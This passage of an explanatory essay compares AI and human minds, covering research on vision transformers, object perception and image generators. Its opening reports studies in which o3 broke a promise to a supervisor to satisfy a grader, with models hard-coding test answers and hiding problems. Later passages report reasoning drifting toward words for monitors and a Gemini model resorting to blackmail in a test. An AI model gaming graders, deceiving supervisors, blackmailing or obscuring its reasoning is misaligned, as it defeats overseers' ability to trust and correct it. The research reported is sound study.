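Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate the two by changing what models believed about the scoring. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents about the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy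 then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish.

A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For a version from early in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points. The documents always described the grader and OpenAI's leaders as favoring opposite behavior, so a model that sided with the leaders would have broken its promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty. Without any of the documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time, which suggests that it already behaved as if finishing were what counted.

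Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Over the run, the models followed the grader's preference more and more often, while their choices among other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that the late version answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data in the message indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

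As a check, the researchers ran the test on a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. So the test seems to detect something about reward-seeking. It can't distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that wants a high score to protect some other aim, such as by avoiding changes to itself.

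The effect did not replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. Perhaps Olmo's reinforcement learning was too light to produce the effect, but one failed replication can't establish that.

Researchers are also trying to work out when to expect an aim like this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. As an invented example of how a trait can spread, suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10 of its 100 attempts at a task. Those 10 attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, and the other 90 succeed 40 percent of the time. The model then earns reward for 6 attempts that included the habit and 36 that didn't. The habit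 appears in 14 percent of the rewarded attempts, compared with 10 percent of all attempts, so training strengthens it and the next round starts from a higher level.

The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task. A trick that helps only with spreadsheets gets less practice if training includes a thousand other kinds of work, but thinking about what the grader will reward may help with all of them. Similarly, in the toy model in the essay *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. This matters particularly for general AI, because developers have to train a system on many kinds of work if they want it to do most kinds.

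A model's starting point can pull the other way. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies behaviour that the model already shows. If a conscientious character is well established before heavy reinforcement learning begins, its habits get the most chances to earn reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of tests, and that the gains carried over to areas outside the training. This is encouraging, but a model that is good at guessing what graders want might also do well on those tests.

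Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that could do well in training, and treats it as far from certain that any of them will arise. A companion piece, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, notes that current models already write test answers directly into their programs and play down problems to score well, but calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent".

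Wanting a high score is a fairly familiar human motive. Many students study only what will be on the exam, and knowing this about a student helps a lot in predicting what they will do. But students want to pass for further reasons, such as getting a job, and they have other motives outside exams. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model's aim is the grader's approval, that aim is undefined once there is no grader. Someone trying to predict the model by its desires would then have no basis for a prediction, unless the model had also kept some of the motives of the character it plays.

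### A private vocabulary

Models trained with heavy reinforcement learning usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning by o3 that was very strange in places. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), an essay about such transcripts, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Another commenter notes that the word "overshadow" appeared as much as 60,000 times more often than in ordinary web text, and that odd words were more common when o3 answered science questions than in tests of scheming. Understandably, people wondered whether the model was inventing a language.

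Researchers now think the oddities in o3's reasoning had at least two causes. The stuttering repetitions seem to come mostly from safety training that followed the reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* attributes this finding to Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has read o3's reasoning from several stages of training. Before the safety training, o3 repeated itself less, but words had already drifted from their usual meanings.

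Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya document this drift in an OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). As reinforcement learning went on, the model wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it from outside the scenario. It also mentioned "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to spot these terms because the words are ordinary and look harmless on their own.

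Other peculiarities are human. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers rewarded long chains of thought slightly less. Its sentences get more clipped as it works, and in puzzles about animals it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations don't necessarily save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but would have taken 89 with the words written out. The essay also describes a model that slipped into Chinese and wrote a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by pronunciation, and since a model doesn't type, it presumably learned the mistake from them.

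This suggests that much of the clipped language imitates hurried human notes, but it doesn't explain o3. The essay's commenters disagree about whether drift is the normal result of reinforcement learning or a quirk of OpenAI's methods. One had read reasoning by many companies' models, including some more capable than o3, and found nothing nearly as odd. Another replied that those companies may have trained their models to write legibly, which would hide the drift. At least one company, DeepSeek, gave its R1 model extra reward for sticking to one language, which made it perform slightly worse, according to a DeepSeek report quoted in a comment on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*. Another comment there describes training at Meta in which gibberish declined at first but could increase again later, when some attempts that contained it happened to succeed.

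Koller (2026) proves in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers allows a model's language to drift without limit, whereas training on example text does not. Such drift is possible because a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score whatever words came before it. In Koller's experiments, drift arose specifically when models learned kinds of reasoning that the base model could not supply. He also proves that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can expect, though DeepSeek's experience suggests that the loss in reward is sometimes small.

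None of this is evidence of an alien motive. "Watchers" is a sensible word for things that watch, and a system can write strangely and still have ordinary motives. Strange writing doesn't always hide much either. According to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, o3 scored as easier to monitor than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude's reasoning is much cleaner to read. But if the language keeps drifting, people will lose one of the few direct ways to find out what a model is trying to do.

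Odd habits may also pass from one model to another, because developers often train new models on answers written by other models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned only from example answers, with no reinforcement learning of its own. It sometimes got confused about the date and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both traits disappeared when the researchers had a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts, but not when they deleted those prompts. A model trained on another model's answers still draws on human writing, but less directly.

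### Will AI become more human or less?

In Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, the cognitive scientists Milena Rmus, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal expect AI to become less human-like as it becomes larger and more capable. They argue that human thinking is the product of tight limits. Someone writing an email draws on a small set of memories, can hold only a few ideas in mind and often has to act quickly. A language model draws on billions of examples, takes in the whole conversation at once and may have minutes to respond. Developers can also keep enlarging it, which nobody can do to a brain. People's rules of thumb evolved to cope with limits the model doesn't have, so even when it gives the same answer as a person, it probably reaches it differently.

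Rmus, Hardy and Agrawal work for a company that sells a tool for telling people from machines, so they have a commercial interest in the difference. They cite studies in which newer or larger models did not always agree more with people. Binz and colleagues' results only partly fit this forecast, since newer base models predicted people better.

Some differences will probably remain however well a model predicts people. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* points out that a language model exists in separate episodes, that people can pause it or run many copies at once, and that it learned language before anything else. The essay also warns against treating every shared weakness as a likeness. People and language models both make things up, but in different patterns and probably for different reasons.

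The roboticist Hans Moravec took the opposite view in his book *Mind Children* (1988), whose title describes future machines as humanity's offspring. People who defend his forecast today argue that training one network on another's output copies something of the original. Human writing is the output of human brains, so they consider a language model closer to a copied brain than to an alien one. They expect culture to matter more than hardware. Alien infants raised by people on Earth, with human television and the internet, might grow up to be mostly like humans despite their alien bodies.

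One objection is that people put only a fraction of their thoughts into words, so a model trained on those words might miss much of the thinking behind them. Moravec's defenders reply that a model can infer thoughts from language, just as it can infer a three-dimensional world from flat pictures. A more serious objection is that the first general AI may not be mainly a product of imitation. If its long-term planning comes from reinforcement learning, that planning could have more in common with AlphaZero's than with a human's.

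Moravec's forecast seems right about pretraining, and what happens after it gives some support to the forecast of growing difference. Which forecast is closer to the truth for the first general AI may depend on how much of its training goes beyond anything people have written about. Koller found that language drifted when a model had to learn reasoning its base model could not supply. If motives work the same way, which nobody has shown, an AI trained mostly to handle insurance claims and write software would keep mostly motives borrowed from people, while one trained for months to coordinate ten thousand copies of itself would be more likely to develop its own, because it would have no human example to draw on.

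## How do people and neural networks divide a scene into things?

An AI with familiar motives could still behave strangely if it divided the world into unfamiliar things. Suppose you ask a household robot to clear the table but leave the flowers. To do what you mean, it has to treat the stems, petals and vase as one thing to leave alone, and the napkin touching the vase as something else. People divide scenes like this without noticing, but brains and neural networks both receive a picture as many separate measurements of light and have to work out which ones belong together.

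### How babies pick out objects

Adults know so much about vases and napkins that it is hard to tell how much of their perception depends on that knowledge, but babies know far less. Babies can't report what they see, but they look longer at things that seem new to them, and psychologists can time this. Elizabeth Spelke's *Principles of Object Perception* (1990) describes experiments in which four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the babies had lost interest, researchers removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Babies who had seen the two ends move together looked longer at the short pieces, as if they had expected a single object. Babies who had seen a stationary rod looked about equally at both.

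The babies connected the ends of a moving object just as readily when it was lopsided and multicoloured as when it was plain and regular. When two stationary objects of different colours, textures and shapes touched each other, three-month-olds treated them as one, whereas adults use those differences to tell such objects apart. Babies can see differences in colour and notice symmetry, but they don't yet use them to decide where one object ends and another begins.

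Babies seem to group surfaces by how they move through space, rather than by how their images move across the eye. In one experiment, the babies sat in a chair that moved back and forth. They connected the two ends of the rod when it moved along with the chair, even though its image stayed nearly still on their eyes. When the rod stood still, its image slid across their eyes, but they did not connect the ends. Babies also used motion to group things by touch. Holding a ring in each hand under a cloth, they took the rings for one object if the two moved rigidly together and for two objects if each moved freely.

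Spelke explains these results with a few principles about how objects move. In the version from Spelke (1994), objects move as connected, bounded units (cohesion), travel on connected, unobstructed paths (continuity), and affect each other's motion only when they touch (contact). Continuity explains why four-month-olds apparently concluded that there were two objects when something disappeared behind one screen and came out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. But a horse and its rider move together, so a child who has only these principles can't tell where the horse ends.

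Psychologists disagree about where such principles come from. Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) describes six systems of "core knowledge" that appear early in infancy and last throughout life. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling this knowledge innate leaves its development unexplained. A four-month-old has already spent four months looking at objects. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that are active soon after birth, accepts that the evidence from babies fits either very early learning or an ability that needs no learning.

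Newborn chicks are useful for studying how object perception develops, because they walk on their first day and researchers can control everything they see from the moment they hatch. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that, in earlier experiments with virtual objects, chicks needed to see objects change slowly and smoothly, as real ones do, to develop normal object perception. This suggests that the kind of visual experience matters even for an animal that needs very little of it.

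In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, researchers raised chicks in chambers containing a single object, rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and trained neural networks on what a chick would have seen there. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks did. Networks that used the order of the images also tended to succeed and fail on the same views as the chicks. The result suggests that a network with no evolutionary history can learn some of what an animal grasps about objects from the way objects behave, although recognising an object from a new angle is different from finding its edges.

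### Chunks that come with practice

People learn other groupings only after years of practice. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, asked three players, from a novice to a master, to copy a chess position that stayed in view, and to rebuild another from memory after seeing it for five seconds. When the players copied, they placed a few pieces, glanced back at the board and placed a few more. When they worked from memory, they placed pieces in quick bursts separated by long pauses. Chase and Simon counted the pieces placed between two glances or two pauses as one chunk.

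The master could rebuild most of a position from a real game, while the novice managed only a few pieces. With the pieces scattered at random, the master did about as badly as the novice. The master therefore didn't have better eyesight or a better memory for pieces in general, but knew thousands of patterns that turn up in real games. (Simon and Fernand Gobet later found, in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, that stronger players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns appear by chance.)

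Two people can see the same chessboard equally clearly and still divide it differently. A novice sees a king, a rook and three pawns where a master sees one castled position. But the master can point to the pieces and explain what they have in common. Nobody can yet do that for the freight planner's groups of shipments, so an unfamiliar group is a much weaker sign of an alien mind than one nobody can explain.

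### An image in 196 pieces

A vision transformer, a common kind of network for interpreting pictures, starts by cutting the picture into squares. One standard version takes an image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high and uses squares 16 pixels across:

224 ÷ 16 = 14 squares along each side, and 14 × 14 = 196 patches.

Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch of 16 × 16 pixels is 768 numbers. The network turns these into a new list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Nothing marks where an object ends. One patch may contain the tip of a cat's ear and a bit of curtain, while the rest of the cat takes up sixty others.

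A language model's tokens are less arbitrary. Developers usually choose them by finding sequences of letters that occur often in text, so most common words get a token of their own. Even when a word like "strawberry" is split, its pieces normally stop at the end of the word, because writers put spaces between words. People have therefore done much of the dividing before the model receives any text. Nobody has done this for a photograph, and the grid falls in the same place whatever the picture shows.

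A vision transformer can still learn to group its patches. In each layer, every patch draws information from the others, and training determines how much it draws from each. If knowing which patches belong together helps with the training task, gradient descent will tend to strengthen the links between them. DINO, a family of vision transformers, learns without labels to produce matching descriptions of altered versions of the same photograph, such as two different crops. If one crop shows a dog's head and the other its back legs, it helps to represent both as parts of a dog. CLIP, another model, learns to match pictures with captions, and treating all the patches of a car alike helps it match a caption such as "the red car".

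### Do the patches add up to objects?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether this happens. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether two patches came from the same object. Most pairs don't, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. The probe reached 90.2 percent accuracy with DINOv2 and 82.9 percent with CLIP. It reached only 76.3 percent with a network trained to fill in missing patches, possibly because such a network can often fill a gap using just the colours and textures around it.

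Li and colleagues also made a picture of two identical red cars, a third red car of a different make and a red boat. DINOv2's early layers linked patches that looked alike, such as the red parts of a car and the boat. Its middle layers linked the patches within each vehicle. By the last layers, the network increasingly grouped all the red cars together. When the researchers shuffled the same-object signal among the patches, the network got worse at outlining individual objects and at its original training task. It therefore seems to use the signal, though Li and colleagues do not claim a causal link to wider abilities.

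In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this grouping resembles ours. They showed 72 students photographs with two flickering dots on them and asked whether the dots were on the same object. The students were right 90 percent of the time. A small classifier, trained on about 30,000 similar examples to make the same judgment from DINOv3's activity, was right 91.9 percent of the time.

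Reaction times reveal more than accuracy because they show which judgements people find hard. The students were quicker when both dots were on the same object, though they slowed down as the dots got further apart. Distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. Adeli and colleagues could predict this whole pattern from DINOv3's activity. Across nine networks, the more clearly a network's patches clustered by object, the better its activity predicted people's reaction times.

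Networks trained on human labels did much worse at this than those trained without labels. Two vision transformers trained to name the contents of photographs reached only 71 and 72 percent. Li and colleagues got 84 percent from a network of that kind, but they used its best layer, which came well before the halfway point, while Adeli and colleagues used the last layer. A network that only has to output "elephant" may not need to keep two elephants separate once it has recognised them. Training a network on human labels therefore doesn't guarantee that it will divide a picture as people do.

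The grouping also weakens with distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe links two patches of the same object when they are *d* patches apart, and found that the results fit

P(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*.

Only the first term fades with distance. On one large set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 for DINOv3, so the first term shrinks to about 37 percent of its size with every 5.5 patches. The probe's judgements were right for 97.5 percent of pairs on the smallest objects but only 61.6 percent on the largest. People also take longer to connect distant parts of an object, but they rarely mistake a bus that fills the picture for several things.

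Networks also have to attach the right features to each object. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much a network's activity reveals about which combinations are present. They used pictures of 18 objects chosen from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape, and calculated that a complete list of the objects in a picture carries 39.9 bits. Their best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5 percent) from the single summary that DINOv2 makes of each picture. They recovered 36.8 bits (92.2 percent) from the full set of patches.

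Huang and colleagues point out that a network may not use everything a probe can find in it. And because researchers train probes on outlines that people drew, a probe can show that a network represents human objects, but it can't reveal whether the network also has groupings that nobody thought to outline.

### Textures and invisible patterns

Some of the best evidence that networks divide pictures in unfamiliar ways comes from a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time. A standard network of the day, trained on more than a million labelled photographs, chose it only 22 percent of the time. Texture is a good guide to what an ordinary photograph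 shows, so training had not pushed the network towards shape.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training pictures in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer identified the object. The same kind of network, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81 percent of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data. The gap between networks and people has since narrowed even without repainted pictures. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87 percent of the time. Adeli and colleagues cite later work in which transformers trained without labels responded strongly to how the parts of a whole picture fit together.

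The tiny alterations that make a classifier change its label are harder to explain by the choice of training pictures. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and the usual way to make one is to apply gradient descent to the picture instead of the network's parameters. The attacker works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the score of a wrong label, then shifts every pixel a little in that direction.

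Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A 224-by-224 colour picture contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose that a label's score is just a weighted sum of these numbers, that each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker changes each number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change pushes the score the same way, it moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15.

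Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.04. A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but the same kind of accumulation explains much of its weakness.

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite shows that the alterations contain patterns useful for classifying ordinary photographs. The team altered photographs of dogs, for example, until a network classified them as cats, and then labelled them "cat". To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored about 63 percent on a test with ten categories, where guessing would score 10 percent, and it could only have learned to do this from the faint patterns in the altered pictures.

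These patterns are perhaps the closest thing in vision to the freight planner's groupings, because they help a network sort pictures correctly but nobody can say what they look like. They may not be completely foreign to human vision, though. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered copies of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. One copy had been altered so that a network would classify it as a cat, and people chose that copy somewhat more often than chance. Developers can also make networks harder to fool by including adversarial examples in training. This makes the networks rely more on features that people can see, but often makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures.

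### Bringing similarity judgements closer

People also group things by kind. Researchers can study this by showing someone three pictures and asking for the odd one out. Given a sparrow, an eagle and a helicopter, most people would pick the helicopter. A network might pick the sparrow, because the other two pictures both show a lot of sky.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, argue that people organise their concepts in levels, from fine distinctions between breeds of dog to broad ones between living and man-made things, and that vision networks capture some of these levels poorly. They trained a "teacher" network to imitate human judgements of similarity, then used its judgements to adjust several leading vision networks. The adjusted networks agreed more closely with people, including on a new set of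 judgements at several levels, and their uncertainty was more like people's. They also did better on other visual tasks and on pictures unlike those in their training.

The adjustment changed how the networks divide things up, since it taught them which pictures belong together without sharpening the pictures. The result also suggests that human categories are useful to a machine, and that developers can move a network toward sharing them. But the comparison covers only things that people already judge, so it provides little evidence about concepts a network might form in work that no person has done.

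### Poor eyesight or different objects?

In 2026 leading models still make visual mistakes that surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers from the 18 models tested, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

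Kelly and colleagues based their questions on ones that at least one model had already failed, so the results don't show how often models misread everyday pictures. Mistakes like these also don't show that a model sees a different set of objects than people do. Someone without their glasses may count three mugs where there are four, but they mean the same thing by "mug" as everyone else. Someone who sees each mug and its saucer as a single dish would divide the scene differently even with glasses on.

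Giving a network a better view can help to tell these cases apart. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP, one of which takes higher-resolution pictures. On one set of coloured shapes, the higher-resolution version captured 56.4 percent of the information about which colour went with which shape, beyond what the colours and shapes alone revealed, compared with 47.7 percent for the other. They also describe an experiment in which a model looked at a grid of figures and reported "a triangle with an X inside", combining the contents of two neighbouring squares. Such errors became much rarer when researchers cut the grid into separate pictures. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, trace errors of this kind to failures in how models track objects by location. These errors look like the result of poor eyesight, or like the mistakes people make when they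 glimpse a crowded scene and remember the right colours on the wrong shapes.

People can also look at a picture again as they work on it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require repeated looks, such as counting separate regions or following a path. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while the best of six models available in July 2026 solved 9 of the 85 problems. A person can follow a path by moving their eyes along it and keeping their place, whereas a model that turns the whole picture into patches once, at the start, has to solve the problem from those patches. The gap is large, but here too the models could share our idea of a region and still miscount.

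Many models can make the same mistakes without dividing a scene in a new way. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models in the original comparison failed 61.8 percent of the counting questions on every attempt. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition, and attributed 53 percent to perception. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. The most common causes were missing a decisive clue and mistaking one object, person or role for another. Networks with similar designs and training data (whose concepts may also converge) can share such weak spots.

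The tendency to group by kind is a better candidate for a real difference. Singal found that a probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling two patches apart when they belonged to different objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than when the objects belonged to different classes. Distance and size did not explain the gap, and simple similarity between the patches explained only about half of it. People sometimes group this way too, as when they see a flock rather than forty sheep, but they can usually switch to seeing individual sheep when they need to. A robot that has to wash your cup but not your neighbour's identical one needs to be able to do the same.

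## What do image generators reveal about a machine's picture of the physical world?

A network that answers questions about a picture reveals only the things it is asked about. If it reports three mugs, the answer doesn't show whether it would expect them to rest on the table or hang above it. A network that draws the scene has to place the mugs, give them shadows and fit fingers around their handles, so it can make visible mistakes that no examiner would have thought to test for. These mistakes are easy to misread, because what they show about the network depends on how it makes pictures and which errors were penalized in training.

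### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, a computer takes a captioned photograph and mixes in random specks:

noisy picture = *a* × photograph + *b* × noise, with *a*² + *b*² = 1.

The photograph is barely speckled when *a* is close to 1 and almost entirely gone when *a* is close to 0. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Its error is the average squared difference between that estimate and the noise the computer added. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce this error over a huge number of photographs and noise levels.

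Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, and one pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and gets noise of −1. The network then receives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If it guesses that the noise was −0.9, its squared error at that pixel is 0.01. That guess implies that the pixel's original brightness was (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ÷ 0.8 = 0.425, which is fairly close to 0.5, so guessing the noise also means guessing the original photograph. The network can do this mostly from neighbouring pixels when the photograph is lightly speckled, but when it is heavily speckled, the network needs something like knowledge of what streets or kitchens usually look like.

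To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and a caption such as "car in the street". The network predicts the noise, the computer removes a little of it, and the process repeats perhaps a few dozen times. Each round moves the picture towards the kind that people have captioned that way, though there is no original photograph under the noise. Many generators strengthen the caption's effect by making two predictions in every round, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerating the difference. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, works on a compressed version of the picture, which another network then expands into pixels.

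Nothing in this procedure refers explicitly to objects, bodies or gravity. A network may come to represent them because that helps it predict noise, but training corrects errors in how it represents a body only as far as they make those predictions worse.

### Why a hand can have six fingers

The generators of 2022 and 2023 were notorious for drawing hands with too many fingers. To see why training did so little to prevent this, take a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 262,144 pixels in all. An extra finger 20 pixels wide and 80 long covers 1,600 of them, or 0.6 percent. Suppose that during training the network is restoring a speckled photograph of a hand, and fills in a finger where the photograph had only background. If that adds 0.5 to the squared error at each of those pixels, the average over the whole picture rises by

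1,600 × 0.5 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.003.

A guess that was off by 0.055 at every pixel would have the same training error, but the result might look like a very slightly different shade of wall. A person would overlook that mistake and find the other one grotesque.

The sixth finger also looks right at close range, because the thing next to a finger in a photograph is very often another finger of about the same width and colour. Hands in photographs grip, fold and overlap, so the number of visible fingers varies a great deal. People know that a hand has five fingers because they have hands, but pictures show this only loosely.

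A network could therefore draw six fingers without representing hands in an alien way. It might not represent a definite number of fingers, or it might represent the number well enough but fail to reproduce it when drawing. The picture looks the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the generator to tell which happened.

### Depth inside, crooked shadows outside

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on flat pictures without any information about depth. They trained probes to read from the network's activity which pixels belonged to the main object and how far away each part of the scene was. The probe's outline of the main object scored 0.85 on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match). Probes on a copy of the network with random parameters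 scored at most 0.30.

This information appeared very early in the 15 steps the generator took to make a picture. The probe could outline the main object at the second step, when a person would have seen little but noise. In one picture of a hotel room, the layout was readable by step 5, while a separate program for judging depth couldn't make it out until step 11. The researchers also altered the network's activity so that the probe placed the object somewhere else. The objects in the finished pictures then typically matched the new outline with a score of 0.69, against a baseline of 0.46, so the network was using this representation to compose the scene.

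The researchers treated other networks' estimates as the correct outlines and depths, and left out the roughly 10 percent of pictures that were visibly corrupted. The result therefore describes what happens inside the generator when it draws successfully.

Even then, the geometry could be wrong. The rails of a straight railway track should converge on a single vanishing point, and the shadows in a room with one lamp should all be consistent with the lamp's position. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) collected generated pictures that had fooled or confused a classifier that looked at pixels. They then trained three other classifiers that never saw the pictures. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines, and the third a map of the perspective. Given a real picture and a generated one, these classifiers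 would rate the generated one as more likely to be generated 72 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the classifier and the type of scene. Pictures that passed the line test often failed the shadow test.

Generated pictures of this kind regularly fool people, who seldom check vanishing points. A crooked shadow may add about as much to a network's training loss as an extra finger, but people notice only the finger. Lists of generators' funny mistakes therefore partly reflect which errors people are good at spotting.

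### The sea around cat island

In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (2023), Stephen Wolfram deliberately looked for strange pictures. A generator like Stable Diffusion turns a caption into a list of numbers (2,304 in the version he used), which guides it as it removes noise to produce a picture. Wolfram started with the list for "a cat in a party hat" and gradually changed the numbers, reaching lists that no caption would produce. At first he got recognisable cats, some of them rather demonic. As he moved further from the original list, he sometimes got a hat with no cat, and then abstract textures. When he moved gradually from the list for a plane to the list for a cat, he found objects with parts that might have been wings, hats or ears.

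Wolfram calls the region of recognisable cats "cat island" and the space between such regions "interconcept space". Pictures from interconcept space statistically resemble photographs on the web, but people have no words for what they show. He also damaged the network by setting the parameters of one of its 391 modules at a time to zero. The effects ranged from a change in only the cat's expression to the absence of any cat.

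He estimates that an island takes up about 10^−600 of the whole space. This makes the nameable part of the machine's imagination sound vanishingly small, but the figure mostly reflects the number of dimensions. If the island and the space were both balls, an island that reached 55 percent as far as the whole space in every direction would fill

0.55^2304 ≈ 10^−598

of it. As with the count of possible minds, a huge ratio of volumes is poor evidence of how different the contents are.

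Nothing in the experiment suggests that the network uses the midpoint between a plane and a cat for any purpose, so the unnamed picture it produces there is not yet a concept. The lists of numbers behind such pictures are unlike those the network received in training, so the pictures show how it extrapolates. To find something like the freight planner's groupings, researchers would have to look for representations that the network relies on when it works normally.

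Wolfram himself points out how human this wilderness is. Its most common recognisable things are people, often torsos without heads, presumably because the web is full of clothing advertisements. He also argues, more convincingly than he does with the islands, that nobody can formally verify that a generator's output resembles real photographs. The judgement therefore rests on human perception, and a creature with different perception might immediately notice something wrong. Sarkar and colleagues' classifiers, which use only lines and shadows, are a modest example of perception that differs from ours.

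### Which features a network trusts

Video generators, many of which apply the same denoising method to whole clips, show what a network predicts will happen next, which a still picture does not. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a simple two-dimensional world of moving shapes in which they could calculate the correct outcome exactly. They trained generators from scratch on up to three million clips, gave them the first three frames of a new clip and measured how well the generators continued it.

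For a ball moving at a constant speed, with speed and size within the range covered in training, the largest generator in the main comparison had an average velocity error of 0.012. That is almost perfect, since the measurement itself gave an error of 0.010 on the true videos. Outside the training range the error was 0.427, and neither a hundred times more data nor a larger network reliably reduced it. The generators did much better at recombining familiar things. In scenes where several objects fell and collided, training on 60 combinations of objects instead of 6 cut the share of implausible videos of new combinations from 67 to 10 percent.

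When the generators failed, they imitated the most similar training clip instead of applying a general rule. A generator trained on fast balls moving in both directions might make a slow ball turn round for no reason, as if it had matched it with a fast ball going the other way. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues set features against each other in pairs and found that the generators gave most weight to colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

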